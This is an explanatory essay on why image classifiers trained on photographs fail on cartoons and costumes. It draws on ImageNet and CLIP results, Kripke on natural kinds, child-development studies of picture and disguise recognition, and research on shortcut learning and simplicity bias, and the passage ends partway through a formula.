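# Why image classifiers trained on photographs miss cartoons and costumes, and what this says about artificial general intelligence

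## What it means to recognise a tiger

Image classification is the task of naming what a picture shows. Since the early 2010s, the leading image classifiers have been neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers tune the weights on large collections of example images until the outputs match the names people gave the images. These networks came to rival people at classifying photographs, but those trained only on photographs often failed on drawings and cartoons of the same things. Some commentators read this failure as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could think, plan, learn and solve problems as competently as a person, is still far away.

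A child who has learned the word "tiger" will usually apply it to a cartoon tiger or a plush toy as readily as to a photograph of the animal. This requires recognising a thing across its renditions, meaning depictions in media other than photographs, such as cartoons, sketches, paintings, toys and sculptures. The same child can also say that the toy is not really a tiger and that a person is inside a tiger costume. This requires a separate ability to tell the thing from its look-alikes, which resemble a member of the category without being one.

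The plush toy is both a rendition and a look-alike. "Tiger" correctly names what the toy depicts, but not what kind of object it is, so a test score on pictures of toys is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the testers meant. Getting better at recognising renditions can also make a system worse at rejecting look-alikes. A system that answered "tiger" to anything with orange and black stripes would do well on many toys and cartoons but would always get the costume wrong.

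A third ability is learning a new concept from few examples, which concerns how a system acquires a skill rather than how good the skill is. A network trained on a million pictures of tigers could handle cartoons and costumes perfectly and still need far more examples than a child to learn a new concept.

### Why a list of visible features is not enough

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argued that no list of visible features, of the kind a machine could check for, can capture what the word "tiger" means. He starts from a dictionary entry discussed by the philosopher Paul Ziff, which describes a tiger as a large, meat-eating, four-legged cat, tawny yellow with blackish stripes and a white belly. Ziff had pointed out that "a three-legged tiger" is not a contradiction, as it would be if having four legs were part of the meaning. Many philosophers dealt with such cases by loosening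 the list into a "cluster concept", which requires only most of the features.

Kripke also denies that a cluster of typical features defines a tiger. Suppose an optical illusion had deceived the explorers who first described tigers, and the animals had only ever had three legs. People would conclude that tigers have three legs, not that tigers don't exist. Kripke thinks the same could happen with colour, diet and every other feature, so tigers might turn out to have none of the features by which people first identified them. Conversely, an animal that looks just like a tiger but proves on examination to be a reptile would not be a tiger. On his account, "tiger" works much like a proper name. People use it to refer to a kind, which they identify through typical instances, and anything that belongs to another kind is not a tiger. He holds that people used the word this way before anyone had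 studied a tiger's internal structure.

Kripke is explaining what a word refers to, not how people recognise tigers, and he accepts that people first identified tigers by their appearance. A reptile that looked exactly like a tiger would fool a zoologist at ten metres, so it would be unfair to expect a machine always to identify an animal's species from pixels. But his argument implies that looking like a tiger is only evidence of being one, and that other evidence can outweigh it. Someone looking at the costume sees stripes, but also a zip and human knees, and gives the zip more weight because of what people know about costumes.

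His cases apply less directly to cartoons, since a cartoon is a picture of a tiger and not a tiger with odd features. Still, if a tiger can lack any one visible feature and still be a tiger, a learner that ties the word to fur texture or to one shade of orange has tied it to the wrong thing, and a drawing is a good way to detect this.

### How a classifier learns from photographs

For most of the 2010s the standard training material was ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. ImageNet's yearly competition used a fixed subset of 1,000 categories, and from 2012 the training set had 1,281,167 images, with between 732 and 1,300 per category. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and search engines, then paid crowd workers to compare each one with a definition of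 the category and vote on whether it contained such an object. The organisers checked 1,500 of the test images themselves and found five wrong labels.

A supervised classifier is a network trained on images of this kind, each of which carries one correct label from a fixed list. The network takes in the pixel values and computes a score z for each of the 1,000 labels. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

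p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_1000))

The training procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to lower −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to the correct label y, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers then freeze the weights and put the network to use. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, compares the frozen network to a static database and gives this as a reason such models adapt poorly to novelty.

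Any pattern of pixels that separates the 1,000 labels in these photographs will lower the network's error, even if it has little to do with what makes something a tiger. Because the probabilities for those labels must add up to one, the network cannot answer "none of these" and has to give a person in a tiger suit one of the labels.

The method worked very well on photographs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning error rates in the competition, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a system's five highest-scoring ones. The error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the network AlexNet won, and to 3.57% in 2015 with the network ResNet. A trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task. But the organisers had collected the test photographs by the same procedure as the training photographs, so these figures measure how well the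 systems classify photographs similar to those they were trained on.

A network that recognises tigers in photographs may not recognise them in other kinds of picture. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given later. Researchers call test data out-of-distribution if its kind was absent or very rare in training, so every cartoon is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on photographs. In *Can a deep net see a cat*, Piekniewski (2016) tried three deep networks on some sketches of a cat, and none of them could identify the sketches with confidence. This was an informal test on a personal blog, with far too few pictures to estimate a failure rate.

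### How a model learns from captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an image-text model, which is a network trained to match images with their captions instead of with a fixed list of labels. The team collected 400 million pairs of an image and a text from the internet. CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a text. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusts both parts so that the vectors of a true pair point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs point apart. As with the classifier, training lowers −log of the probability of the right answer, but the candidate answers are the 32,768 captions in the batch instead of 1,000 permanent labels. A second term does the same for matching each caption to its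 image.

To classify a picture with the trained CLIP model, a user writes each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a tiger." The model converts the sentences and the picture into vectors and selects the sentence whose vector is most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot use because the model uses no labelled examples for the task. On ImageNet, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original version of a ResNet classifier trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs. Writing "A photo of a" before the label raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the label alone. Because the labels are ordinary text, the user can also add "a cartoon of a tiger" or "a person in a tiger costume" to the list, though the model may still choose the wrong one.

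Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" for tests on datasets that are new to the model, though the model may have seen many examples of the things in them. They collected CLIP's training data using 500,000 search queries, with up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each, and the queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. "Tiger" was almost certainly among them, so CLIP may have trained on many times more tiger images than the maximum of 1,300 in an ImageNet category. The procedure they describe does not restrict the images to photographs, so a cartoon tiger that is out-of-distribution for an ImageNet classifier may be ordinary for CLIP. They found that their zero-shot models were much more robust than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy, but that finding alone does not show how much of the advantage came from training on similar pictures.

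Captions are probably a weaker training signal for telling a tiger from its look-alikes. People write "tiger" under pictures of toys and costumes as well as the animal, so a model that learns only which words go with which images gets little training in separating them.

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. In a common design, an image network, often trained much as CLIP was, converts the picture into a series of vectors, which the language model processes together with the user's question. CLIP can only rank sentences by how well they fit a picture, but a user can ask a vision-language model what a drawing depicts and then, separately, whether the picture shows a live animal. The model can also use what it learned from text about costumes and toys, the kind of knowledge that made the zip decisive in the example above.

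### What counts as few examples

In few-shot learning, a system is given a few examples of a new category or task, often one to sixteen per category, and is then tested on others. One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it needs fewer examples to reach the same level of skill.

Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled examples it takes to match a verbal description. They trained simple classifiers on CLIP's image vectors, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled examples per category, and compared them with CLIP working from the category names alone. The classifiers needed a median of 5.4 examples per category to match CLIP, though estimates for individual datasets ranged from less than one to 184. The researchers' explanation is that a name avoids an ambiguity that examples have. One photograph of a tiger also shows grass, a tail and the colour orange, and from the picture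 alone, the label could refer to any of these. A learner with only one or two examples has to resolve the ambiguity mostly from earlier learning.

Comparisons of sample efficiency depend heavily on how much earlier training or experience is counted. CLIP needs no labelled tigers for a new test, but it was first trained on 400 million captioned images. Similarly, in the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant objects to the idea that people learn to drive in thirty hours, because those hours come after roughly two decades of other experience. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues more generally that critics who call deep networks data-hungry and brittle rely on biased comparisons with people. Although these points do not show that networks are as efficient as people, they show that "a child needs one example and a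 network needs a thousand" compares two different quantities unless the child's earlier years and the network's earlier training are both counted.

### The banana question

In a forum post of 22 November 2025, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard (2025) asks whether a convolutional neural network (a common type of image network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture) trained on 1,000 labelled photographs of bananas could recognise a cartoon banana. Bouchard uses the question to illustrate generalisation, defined as the ability to understand things that the training data represent poorly, as part of a longer argument that AGI is unlikely soon. The amount of data is realistic, since ImageNet has about 1,000 photographs per category.

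Bouchard lists data efficiency as a separate problem from generalisation, and the banana example involves both. A network might need 1,000 photographs to learn bananas and then recognise cartoon ones easily, or it might learn from five photographs and fail on every drawing. Costumes are a separate issue, because a network that recognises cartoon bananas could still label a person in a banana suit as fruit.

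In the discussion below the post, a commenter objected to Bouchard's statement that language models had made "no progress" on such problems. Bouchard granted that all deep networks since AlexNet generalise in an extremely limited sense, for instance to a dog wearing a party hat, but maintained that the image classifiers of 2025 are no closer than those of 2015 to seeing as people do. In a test cited in the thread, which used no cartoons, AI models correctly named 99.6% of pictures of 3D objects in typical poses and 67.1% in unusual ones, such as a folding chair upside down, while people did equally well on both. This suggests that the weakness extends beyond drawings. It does not settle the question about cartoons, because a model could have learned to recognise cartoons from thousands of examples while seeing very few upside-down chairs.

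Whether a cartoon tiger is a real test of recognition across renditions depends on the system. It is for the network Bouchard describes, which was trained only on photographs, and networks of that kind often failed it. CLIP or a vision-language model would be much more likely to succeed, but Bouchard might not accept the success as generalisation. In a footnote to another post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), he warns against confusing generalisation with the ability to do more things after training on data about more things. By that standard, a correct answer counts only if the model's training data did not already contain images of that kind. This requirement is reasonable but hard to check for a model trained on hundreds of millions of images from the internet, and it is no easier to check for a child who has grown up with picture books.

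## How people recognise pictures, caricatures and disguises

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested parts of the idea that a toddler can see a few tigers, work out what they have in common and from then on recognise a tiger in any form. Children show some of these abilities before their second birthday, but others take until school age, and several depend on how many names and pictures a child already knows.

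### Naming pictures without lessons

Most children grow up with picture books, so it is hard to tell whether they have to learn to understand drawings, as they later learn to read, or can recognise what a drawing shows without learning how. Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, studied a boy whose parents had taught him words only from toys and other solid objects, kept pictures away from him as far as they could, and never let him hear anyone name one. This ended when he was 19 months old, because he had begun to look for pictures himself. He saw a horse on the television in the next room and shouted "dog", and he pointed to a transfer of babies on his high chair and said "baby".

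The researchers then handed him 21 cards with drawings and photographs of familiar things such as a car, a shoe, a doll and some keys. With one exception, he saw the outline drawing of each thing before any photograph of it, so he could not recognise the photograph first and then match the drawing to it. Because his parents knew which card he was looking at and might have heard what they expected, two judges who had not been present worked from tape recordings. After listening to him name the real objects to get used to his pronunciation, they received a list of eight possible names and used his answers alone to work out which pictures he had seen, and in what order. They identified the line drawings far more accurately than guessing would explain (the probability of a chance result was well under 1%).

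He then spent a month with picture books, during which nobody named or reacted to anything he pointed at, and he did well on a second set of pictures too. He called one drawing of a wire cube a "box" at once but was unsure about a second drawing of the same cube, which the researchers would not have expected of an adult. They thought the order of the cards might explain his trouble with the second drawing.

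The boy had seen a few pictures. He had passed a Japanese print on the wall and many roadside billboards, and had come across picture books six times before someone gently took them away. Hochberg and Brooks accept that a child who had never seen any picture might have failed, though they think it improbable. Their result therefore concerns instruction more than exposure. They set out to test the claim that nobody can recognise an outline drawing without being taught, and one child is enough to refute it. His success does not show how common the ability is at 19 months or when it begins, and he saw plain drawings of things he knew well, not cartoons with exaggerated features. Later evidence on toddlers is less uniform. Zhu (2025), in a table of studies of how children understand pictures, lists both successes and failures with black-and-white line drawings.

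Infants can sort silhouettes much earlier. In *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001), Paul Quinn and colleagues relied on infants' tendency to look longer at something new. An infant who has seen a series of cat silhouettes and then looks longer at a dog silhouette than at another cat has noticed a difference between the two kinds of shape. The infants formed separate categories for cats and dogs, which shows that they can group outlines by shape, but not that they connect a silhouette with an animal.

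### Objects reduced to a few blocks

A line drawing can still include telling details, such as the laces on a shoe. Linda Smith's *Learning to Recognize Objects* (2003) tested what happens without those details. It compared how children aged about 18 to 24 months recognised richly detailed, typical examples of common objects and "shape caricatures" of the same objects. Each caricature consisted of two to four simple solids, such as cubes, spheres and cones, arranged like the object's main parts (Augustine, Smith and Jones, 2011). Adults immediately recognise what these models represent.

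When an experimenter asked toddlers a question such as "Where is the ice cream?", the younger children with smaller vocabularies almost always found the detailed version but failed with the caricature. Slightly older children who knew more words did equally well with both. The change took place within about eight months, with the dividing line at around 100 nouns. The children's play with the objects showed the same pattern as their answers.

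The caricatures lack both the surface detail and the finer parts of the shape found in the detailed objects. To separate these two differences, *Developmental changes in visual object recognition between 18 and 24 months* (Pereira and Smith, 2009) added a third kind of object, which kept the full, detailed shape but had no colour or texture. The less advanced children had little trouble with these objects and fell behind only on the caricatures. So for toddlers of this age, losing an object's colour and texture matters much less than losing its characteristic parts. Smith's later review, *From Fragments to Geometric Shape* (2009), proposes that children first recognise things from local fragments, and between 18 and 24 months shift to using the geometric shape of the whole.

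The cause of the shift is less clear. Learning names might teach children to attend to overall shape, but seeing overall shape might equally make names easier to learn, or both might follow from general maturity. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, tested a large group of toddlers once and followed a smaller group for six months. They found that children begin to recognise the sparse shapes before they extend new names to objects of the same shape. This order does not show that vocabulary growth causes the first change.

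These findings are compatible with the case of the boy who named drawings at 19 months. His pictures showed familiar things in outline, and a child who relies on fragments can use a wheel or a heel in an outline as well as on the object itself. But the findings count against the idea that a child who recognises a thing has already abstracted its form, since an 18-month-old may find the toy ice cream every time and still not recognise an ice cream represented by a ball on a cone.

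### From the page to the real thing

Recognising a familiar thing in a picture is easier than learning about an unfamiliar one from a picture. In 2008 Patricia Ganea and colleagues tested this kind of learning with children of 15 and 18 months. An experimenter read each child a picture book of familiar and new objects and named the new ones. Some children saw photographs, some saw colour drawings that closely resembled the photographs, and others saw colour cartoons, which were less detailed and more distorted. The experimenter then checked whether the child could find the named object in the book and would apply the name to the real object.

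Strouse, Nyhout and Ganea (2018) summarise the results in *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*. Both 15- and 18-month-olds could find the named object in the book, whether the pictures were photographs, realistic drawings or cartoons. The 18-month-olds also applied the name to the real object after seeing any of the three kinds of picture, but the 15-month-olds did so only after photographs and realistic drawings. When the test was a picture of the same kind of object in a different colour, children of both ages who had read the cartoon book failed.

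The 18-month-olds may have succeeded by picking the object that looked more like the picture, without understanding that the picture stands for anything. The test offered two real objects, and *Toddlers' referential understanding of pictures*, a later paper by Ganea and others, notes that children used the resemblance between picture and object to choose between them. The failure with cartoons fits this explanation, because a cartoon is a poorer match. But Strouse and colleagues cite other experiments as evidence that children grasp in their second year that pictures represent things, so toddlers probably do more than match by eye.

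Children's difficulty with drawings lasts a little longer when they have to learn an action instead of a name. Gabrielle Simcock and Judy DeLoache read dozens of children a book about making a rattle from a stick, a jar and a wooden ball, then gave them the materials. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that when the book was illustrated with photographs, children of 18, 24 and 30 months all got further than children who had not seen the book, though few finished the rattle. When it was illustrated with coloured line drawings, only the two older groups learned anything from it.

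By the age of three, realism in pictures matters less for some purposes. Wimmer, Robinson and colleagues (2014), in *Getting the Picture*, ran three experiments with 428 children aged three to five, using photographs, coloured drawings and schematic drawings. In one, an object changed after someone had photographed or drawn it, and the children had to distinguish the picture from the changed object. They confused the two about equally often with all three kinds of picture. But when they had to pick the picture that best represented an object, they chose the photograph. The researchers conclude that realism helps a child establish that a picture shows a particular thing, and stops mattering once the child has accepted this.

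People looking at a cartoon must also work out which of its features belong to the real thing. Strouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which three- to five-year-olds heard stories about animals that were new to them. When the stories gave the animals human traits, the children more often said that the real animals, shown in photographs, felt proud or had friends. These children connected the storybook animal with the real one but did not know enough about animals to discard what the storyteller had made up.

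### Recognising other children's drawings

Unlike professional illustrations, most of the drawings children see by other children are not made to be recognised. For *Parallel developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings*, Long, Fan and colleagues (2024) collected 37,770 drawings of 48 kinds of thing from 8,084 children aged two to ten, using a touchscreen kiosk they installed in a children's science museum. They then added a guessing game to the kiosk, in which a child saw an earlier visitor's drawing and chose what it showed from four photographs of similar things, such as a dog, a bird, a fish and a rabbit.

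The researchers analysed guesses from 1,789 children aged three to ten. The three-year-olds scored only slightly above the 25% expected by chance, and scores rose steadily with age. On trials that showed a photograph instead of a drawing, every age group averaged between 90% and 93%. The younger children therefore understood the game, although the photograph scores are high partly because the researchers kept only children who got more than three-quarters of those trials right.

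A score near chance does not mean that three-year-olds cannot recognise drawings, because the researchers picked the drawings at random from the whole collection and many were scribbles that no one could identify. The researchers also measured how distinctive each drawing was, using a neural network trained on ImageNet photographs and a simple classifier trained on the children's drawings. Children of all ages did better on more distinctive drawings, but the older children gained more from each increase in distinctiveness, so a ten-year-old makes better use of a feature such as long ears than a three-year-old does.

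The children's own drawings improved in parallel. Part of the improvement came from steadier hands, since children who traced shapes more accurately also drew more recognisable pictures. But age still had an effect after Long and colleagues accounted for tracing skill, drawing time and number of strokes. Practice at drawing a particular thing did not explain the improvement either. A separate group of 50 parents reported that children rarely draw ice cream and often draw dogs, but the ice creams were easier to recognise. Even drawings the classifier misidentified tended to show whether the child had meant to draw something alive, and whether it was large or small.

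The researchers suggest that both skills improve because children's visual concepts become more refined. They found that the things children had trouble drawing also tended to be hard to recognise, with a correlation of 0.53. That correlation is based on 16 categories, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.81, so the true link could be very weak or very strong. The sessions were anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether the children who drew rabbits well were also the ones who recognised them well. They also compared children of different ages rather than following the same children as they grew up.

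### When children see through a disguise

In the examples so far, the right answer was to apply the same name despite a change in appearance. With a disguise, a child has to withhold the name that the appearance suggests. DeVries (1969), in *Constancy of generic identity in the years three to six*, introduced children to a live, good-natured cat and then fitted it with a realistic mask of a fierce dog. The children could see the cat's hindquarters while DeVries put the mask on, so they had good reason to think it was the same animal. She asked them what the animal was now and what it could do.

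Although they had just stroked the cat, many of the three-year-olds said that it had become a dog once it was wearing a mask. Most of the six-year-olds said that it was still a cat and only looked like a dog, and the children in between gave mixed answers. Asking what an animal is "now" may suggest to a small child that something has changed, or invite the child to play along, so the results may overstate how easily the youngest children were fooled.

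Children follow a similar timetable in experiments with deceptive objects. In a common version, a child handles an eraser that looks like a bar of chocolate, then answers two questions about what it looks like and what it really is. Three-year-olds often give the same answer to both, four-year-olds do so less often, and five-year-olds make few mistakes. The young children's usual mistake with such objects is to answer "an eraser" both times. The masked cat's appearance misleads them about what it is, whereas knowing that the object is an eraser seems to keep them from saying that it looks like chocolate. In both cases, they have difficulty keeping what a thing looks like separate from what it is.

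*Three-Year-Olds Understand Appearance and Reality* (Moll and Tomasello, 2011) describes two studies of whether children can distinguish what an object looks like from what it is. In the first, an adult showed three-year-olds a deceptive object and an ordinary one, and asked for either "the real" one or the one that "looks like" it. The children could work out which object the adult wanted. In the second, they saw only one deceptive object, such as an eraser that looked like a chocolate bar. They had to indicate both what it looked like and what it was by choosing between a chocolate bar and a regular eraser, and they failed. A three-year-old might therefore pick out the real tiger when a toy tiger stands beside it, yet have trouble saying of the toy alone that it looks like a tiger and is really a toy.

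Permanent changes mislead children until a later age. In a 1989 book, the psychologist Frank Keil compared how children think about natural kinds, such as animals, and artefacts. He told them stories in which someone alters an animal or an object step by step until it looks like something else. In the best-known story, doctors dye a raccoon black, give it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it, so that it looks and smells like a skunk. Children of about five usually said that it was now a skunk, most children of about nine said that it was still a raccoon, and seven-year-olds fell in between. Answers about artefacts did not change with age, and both children and adults agreed that a coffee pot rebuilt as a bird feeder is a bird feeder.

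The five-year-olds rejected some transformations, insisting that a horse in a zebra costume was still a horse and that a porcupine altered to look like a cactus was still an animal. So children stop being misled by a costume at around five or six, but many still think until seven or later that surgery can turn one animal into another. Keil also told children about animals that looked like horses but turned out to have the insides and parents of cows, an example close to Kripke's tiger that proves to be a reptile. The youngest children tended to call such an animal a horse, and the older ones a cow. If Kripke is right about how adults use "tiger", children take several years to start using animal names as adults do.

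In all of these experiments, the children watched the disguise go on, handled the object or heard how the change had happened. The experiments therefore measure what children believe about identity when they know the facts, and provide little evidence of how well a child would spot a costume in a single photograph. An image classifier has only the photograph, so its errors are not directly comparable with a three-year-old's mistake about a cat in a mask.

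### One example of a new word

The strongest evidence for rapid learning in childhood comes from experiments on words. In 1978 Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had a nursery teacher use an unfamiliar word, "chromium", for olive green. The teacher pointed out two trays to a three- or four-year-old and asked for "the chromium one, not the blue one". The child could infer from the contrast with blue that the word named a colour, and could bring the right tray without having heard the word before. When the researchers tested the children about a week later, many remembered something about the word. Carey and Bartlett called this "fast mapping", and later writers have often cited the experiment as proof that children learn a word from a single exposure.

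Most of the children had retained only partial knowledge of the word. Some knew that "chromium" was a colour word but not which colour it named, and others had only become less sure what to call olive green. Carey distinguished this quick first step from a slow second one, in which a child works out exactly what the word covers over many further encounters. The experiment made the first step easy, because the teacher's sentence ruled out every interpretation except the colour of one tray.

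Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) studied how far children extend a new name after seeing one example. They showed two- and three-year-olds a small U-shaped wooden object, called it a "dax", and asked which of several objects that differed from it in shape, size or material were also daxes. The children extended the name to objects of the same shape, even if these were much larger or made of something quite different, and rejected objects of another shape. The preference for shape was stronger at three than at two, and stronger still in adults. It was weaker when the experimenter didn't name the object and asked only which objects went together, so the children who heard a name were not simply judging what looked alike.

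Researchers call this preference the shape bias. It makes first words easier to learn from a single example, because a child who assumes that objects with the same shape share a name need not consider whether "dax" means wooden things or blue things. It should also help with cartoons, which usually change an animal's colour and texture more than its shape. But it gives the wrong answer for look-alikes such as a plush tiger or a person in a good tiger suit, which have roughly the right outline, so children have to learn these exceptions.

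Children seem to acquire the rule at least partly through learning names. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) held repeated play sessions with 17-month-olds over several weeks, naming new objects from categories whose members shared a shape. By the end, these children applied unfamiliar names to other objects of the same shape, which children of that age do not usually do. They had also learned new object names outside the laboratory faster than untrained children. This is better evidence about cause than the correlations with vocabulary, because the experimenters decided which children received the training. However, the groups were small, and the experiment shows only that naming can produce the preference, not how much of it arises that way in ordinary life.

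The size of the shape bias also depends on how researchers test for it. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review three decades of experiments in *Lessons from the Shape Bias* and consider the effect robust. But laboratories have defined and measured it differently, and small changes to the task or the choice of children alter the result. Any age at which children are said to have the shape bias is therefore approximate.

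By two and a half, most children need to see only one example of a new object to extend its name sensibly to others. By then they have spent thirty months looking at objects and have learned several hundred names, most of which refer to things that share a shape. They learn from the single example which object the new name belongs to, but they already assume from earlier examples that things with the same name share a shape.

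## Why training on photographs can miss the concept

Children expect things of the same shape to share a name, but a supervised classifier starts without this bias. Its training rewards the use of any visible cue that predicts the photographs' labels, including cues that are missing or misleading in a drawing.

### What the training procedure rewards

Engineers train most classifiers by empirical risk minimisation, which means looking for the model with the least average error on the training data. For n images x_1 … x_n with labels y_1 … y_n, they try to minimise

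R(f) = [loss(f(x_1), y_1) + … + loss(f(x_n), y_n)] / n

Here f is the network, and the loss for one image is usually −log p(y), the penalty described earlier for giving the correct label a low probability. The engineers then test the network on images they drew at random from the same collection but did not use for training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat a good result on this test as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source, but that guarantee does not cover data from other sources.

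A tiger's outline, its striped coat, the long grass around it and the blurred background common in wildlife photographs can all help a network lower its average loss. The best weight for each cue depends on how well it predicts the labels in the training photographs. In photographs of real tigers, the striped coat is almost always a reliable sign, so the training data contain very little evidence that people also draw tigers without one.

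### A calculation with two cues

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of photographs of tigers and of one other animal, and a learner sees only the shape and texture in each. In this made-up example, shape indicates the right animal in 90% of the photographs and texture in 99%. Within each class, errors in the two cues are independent.

Let s be +1 if the shape points to a tiger and −1 if it points to the other animal, and let t be the same for texture. The learner computes

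score = w_s × s + w_t × t
P(tiger) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

With enough photographs, the average loss is lowest when each cue's weight equals the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right. That weight is ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20 for shape and ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99 = 4.60 for texture.

When the learner sees a picture with a tiger's shape and the other animal's texture, the score is 2.20 − 4.60 = −2.40, so it gives tiger a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. This matches the count in photographs. The cues disagree in 108 of every 1,000 photographs, and texture is right in 99 of those and shape in 9, which is 1/12. Following texture is therefore the correct policy for photographs, with 99% accuracy. On drawings whose texture is right only half the time, the same policy is 50% accurate, while following shape alone would be 90% accurate.

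Now suppose that a fifth of the training images are renditions of this kind, with shape still right 90% of the time. Texture is then right in 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50% = 89.2% of the training images, and its best weight falls to ln(0.892/0.108) = 2.11, slightly below the weight for shape. The probability that the learner calls the conflicting picture a tiger rises to about 52%. Only the training data have changed. Shape gets the larger weight once renditions make up more than about 18% of the collection.

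This learner now favours shape in photographs too, where its accuracy drops from 99% to 90%. A learner that could also tell drawings from photographs would do better by keeping separate weights for each, and a large network has ample capacity to do something similar. With separate weights, the learner would classify drawings well but still give only an 8% probability of "tiger" to a photograph of a tiger shape with the wrong texture. So a network that scores better on cartoons after training on them may not have changed how it recognises tigers in general.

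Neither version of the learner can reject a good tiger costume. When both shape and texture match a tiger's, the learner gives a 99.9% probability of a tiger if trained on the original data, and 98.7% if the renditions are included. To reject the costume, it would need another cue, such as the zip, and training images in which that cue changes the label.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The researchers demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers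 broke the link between object and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their appearance.

At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People think of shape as the intended solution, but nothing in the training images indicates this. Testing on new images of the same kind doesn't distinguish the rules either, because all three classify those images correctly.

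The article collects similar cases from real use. A network that recognised cows on grass failed when the cows were on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Animals also rely on unintended cues. Rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour were smelling the paint.

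Geirhos and his co-authors add that such networks do generalise, but in ways people did not intend. For example, networks trained on photographs of guitars have labelled abstract patterns as guitars with high certainty. A classifier may likewise miss a cartoon tiger because it consistently applies what it learned and the picture lacks the cue it relies on. However, the idea of a shortcut does not predict which cue a network will use when several are available.

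### When an easier cue beats a more reliable one

In the two-cue example, the model relied on texture because it was the better predictor. Experiments on simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules, show that a model can also rely on a cue because it is easier to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour is simple and fails only on polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more complicated but almost always right.

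The researchers measured how simple a cue is by counting the straight pieces that the boundary between two classes needs if a classifier uses that cue alone. If all positive examples lie at one end of a scale and all negative ones at the other, a single cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands along the scale, the classifier needs four cuts. The researchers then built artificial data with one single-cut cue and many five-band cues, each of which was enough on its own for perfect accuracy.

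The trained networks used only the single-cut cue. Scrambling all the other cues didn't change their answers, even when there were 249 of them. When the researchers removed the simple cue, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complicated ones. In another dataset, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and every complicated cue was right 100% of the time, yet the networks still relied on the simple cue and got about 5% of the test cases wrong. Neither a long search for better training settings nor combining several networks fixed this.

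The team repeated the test with images that placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to read the digit and ignored the vehicle completely, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that their finding extends from such data to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that researchers had used partly artificial images because no general definition of a "feature" existed. They supply a definition and establish the bias rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than any competitive image classifier. Texture is plausibly the simpler cue in photographs, but this remains an assumption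 because nobody can simply count the cuts needed to separate tigers from other animals by their outlines.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. Like the example above, their experiments use two cues of known reliability, so they can calculate how much the best possible classifier would rely on each. They then measure how much more a trained network relies on the more available cue. Linear models stayed close to the optimum, but networks with a single layer of standard nonlinear units relied too much on the more available cue, and adding layers increased this excess. In an image version, the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the 2015 competition winner, relied too much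 on the circle when the circle was larger, even if the square predicted the class better.

If texture is more available than shape, the two-cue calculation underestimates the problem. A real network might keep using texture even after it became the less reliable cue, in which case a training set with 18% renditions would not be enough to make the network switch to shape.

Some of the theory concerns the speed of learning. For very wide networks trained on squared error, the part of the error that belongs to a given pattern in the data shrinks over training time t according to

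remaining share = exp(−η × λ × t)

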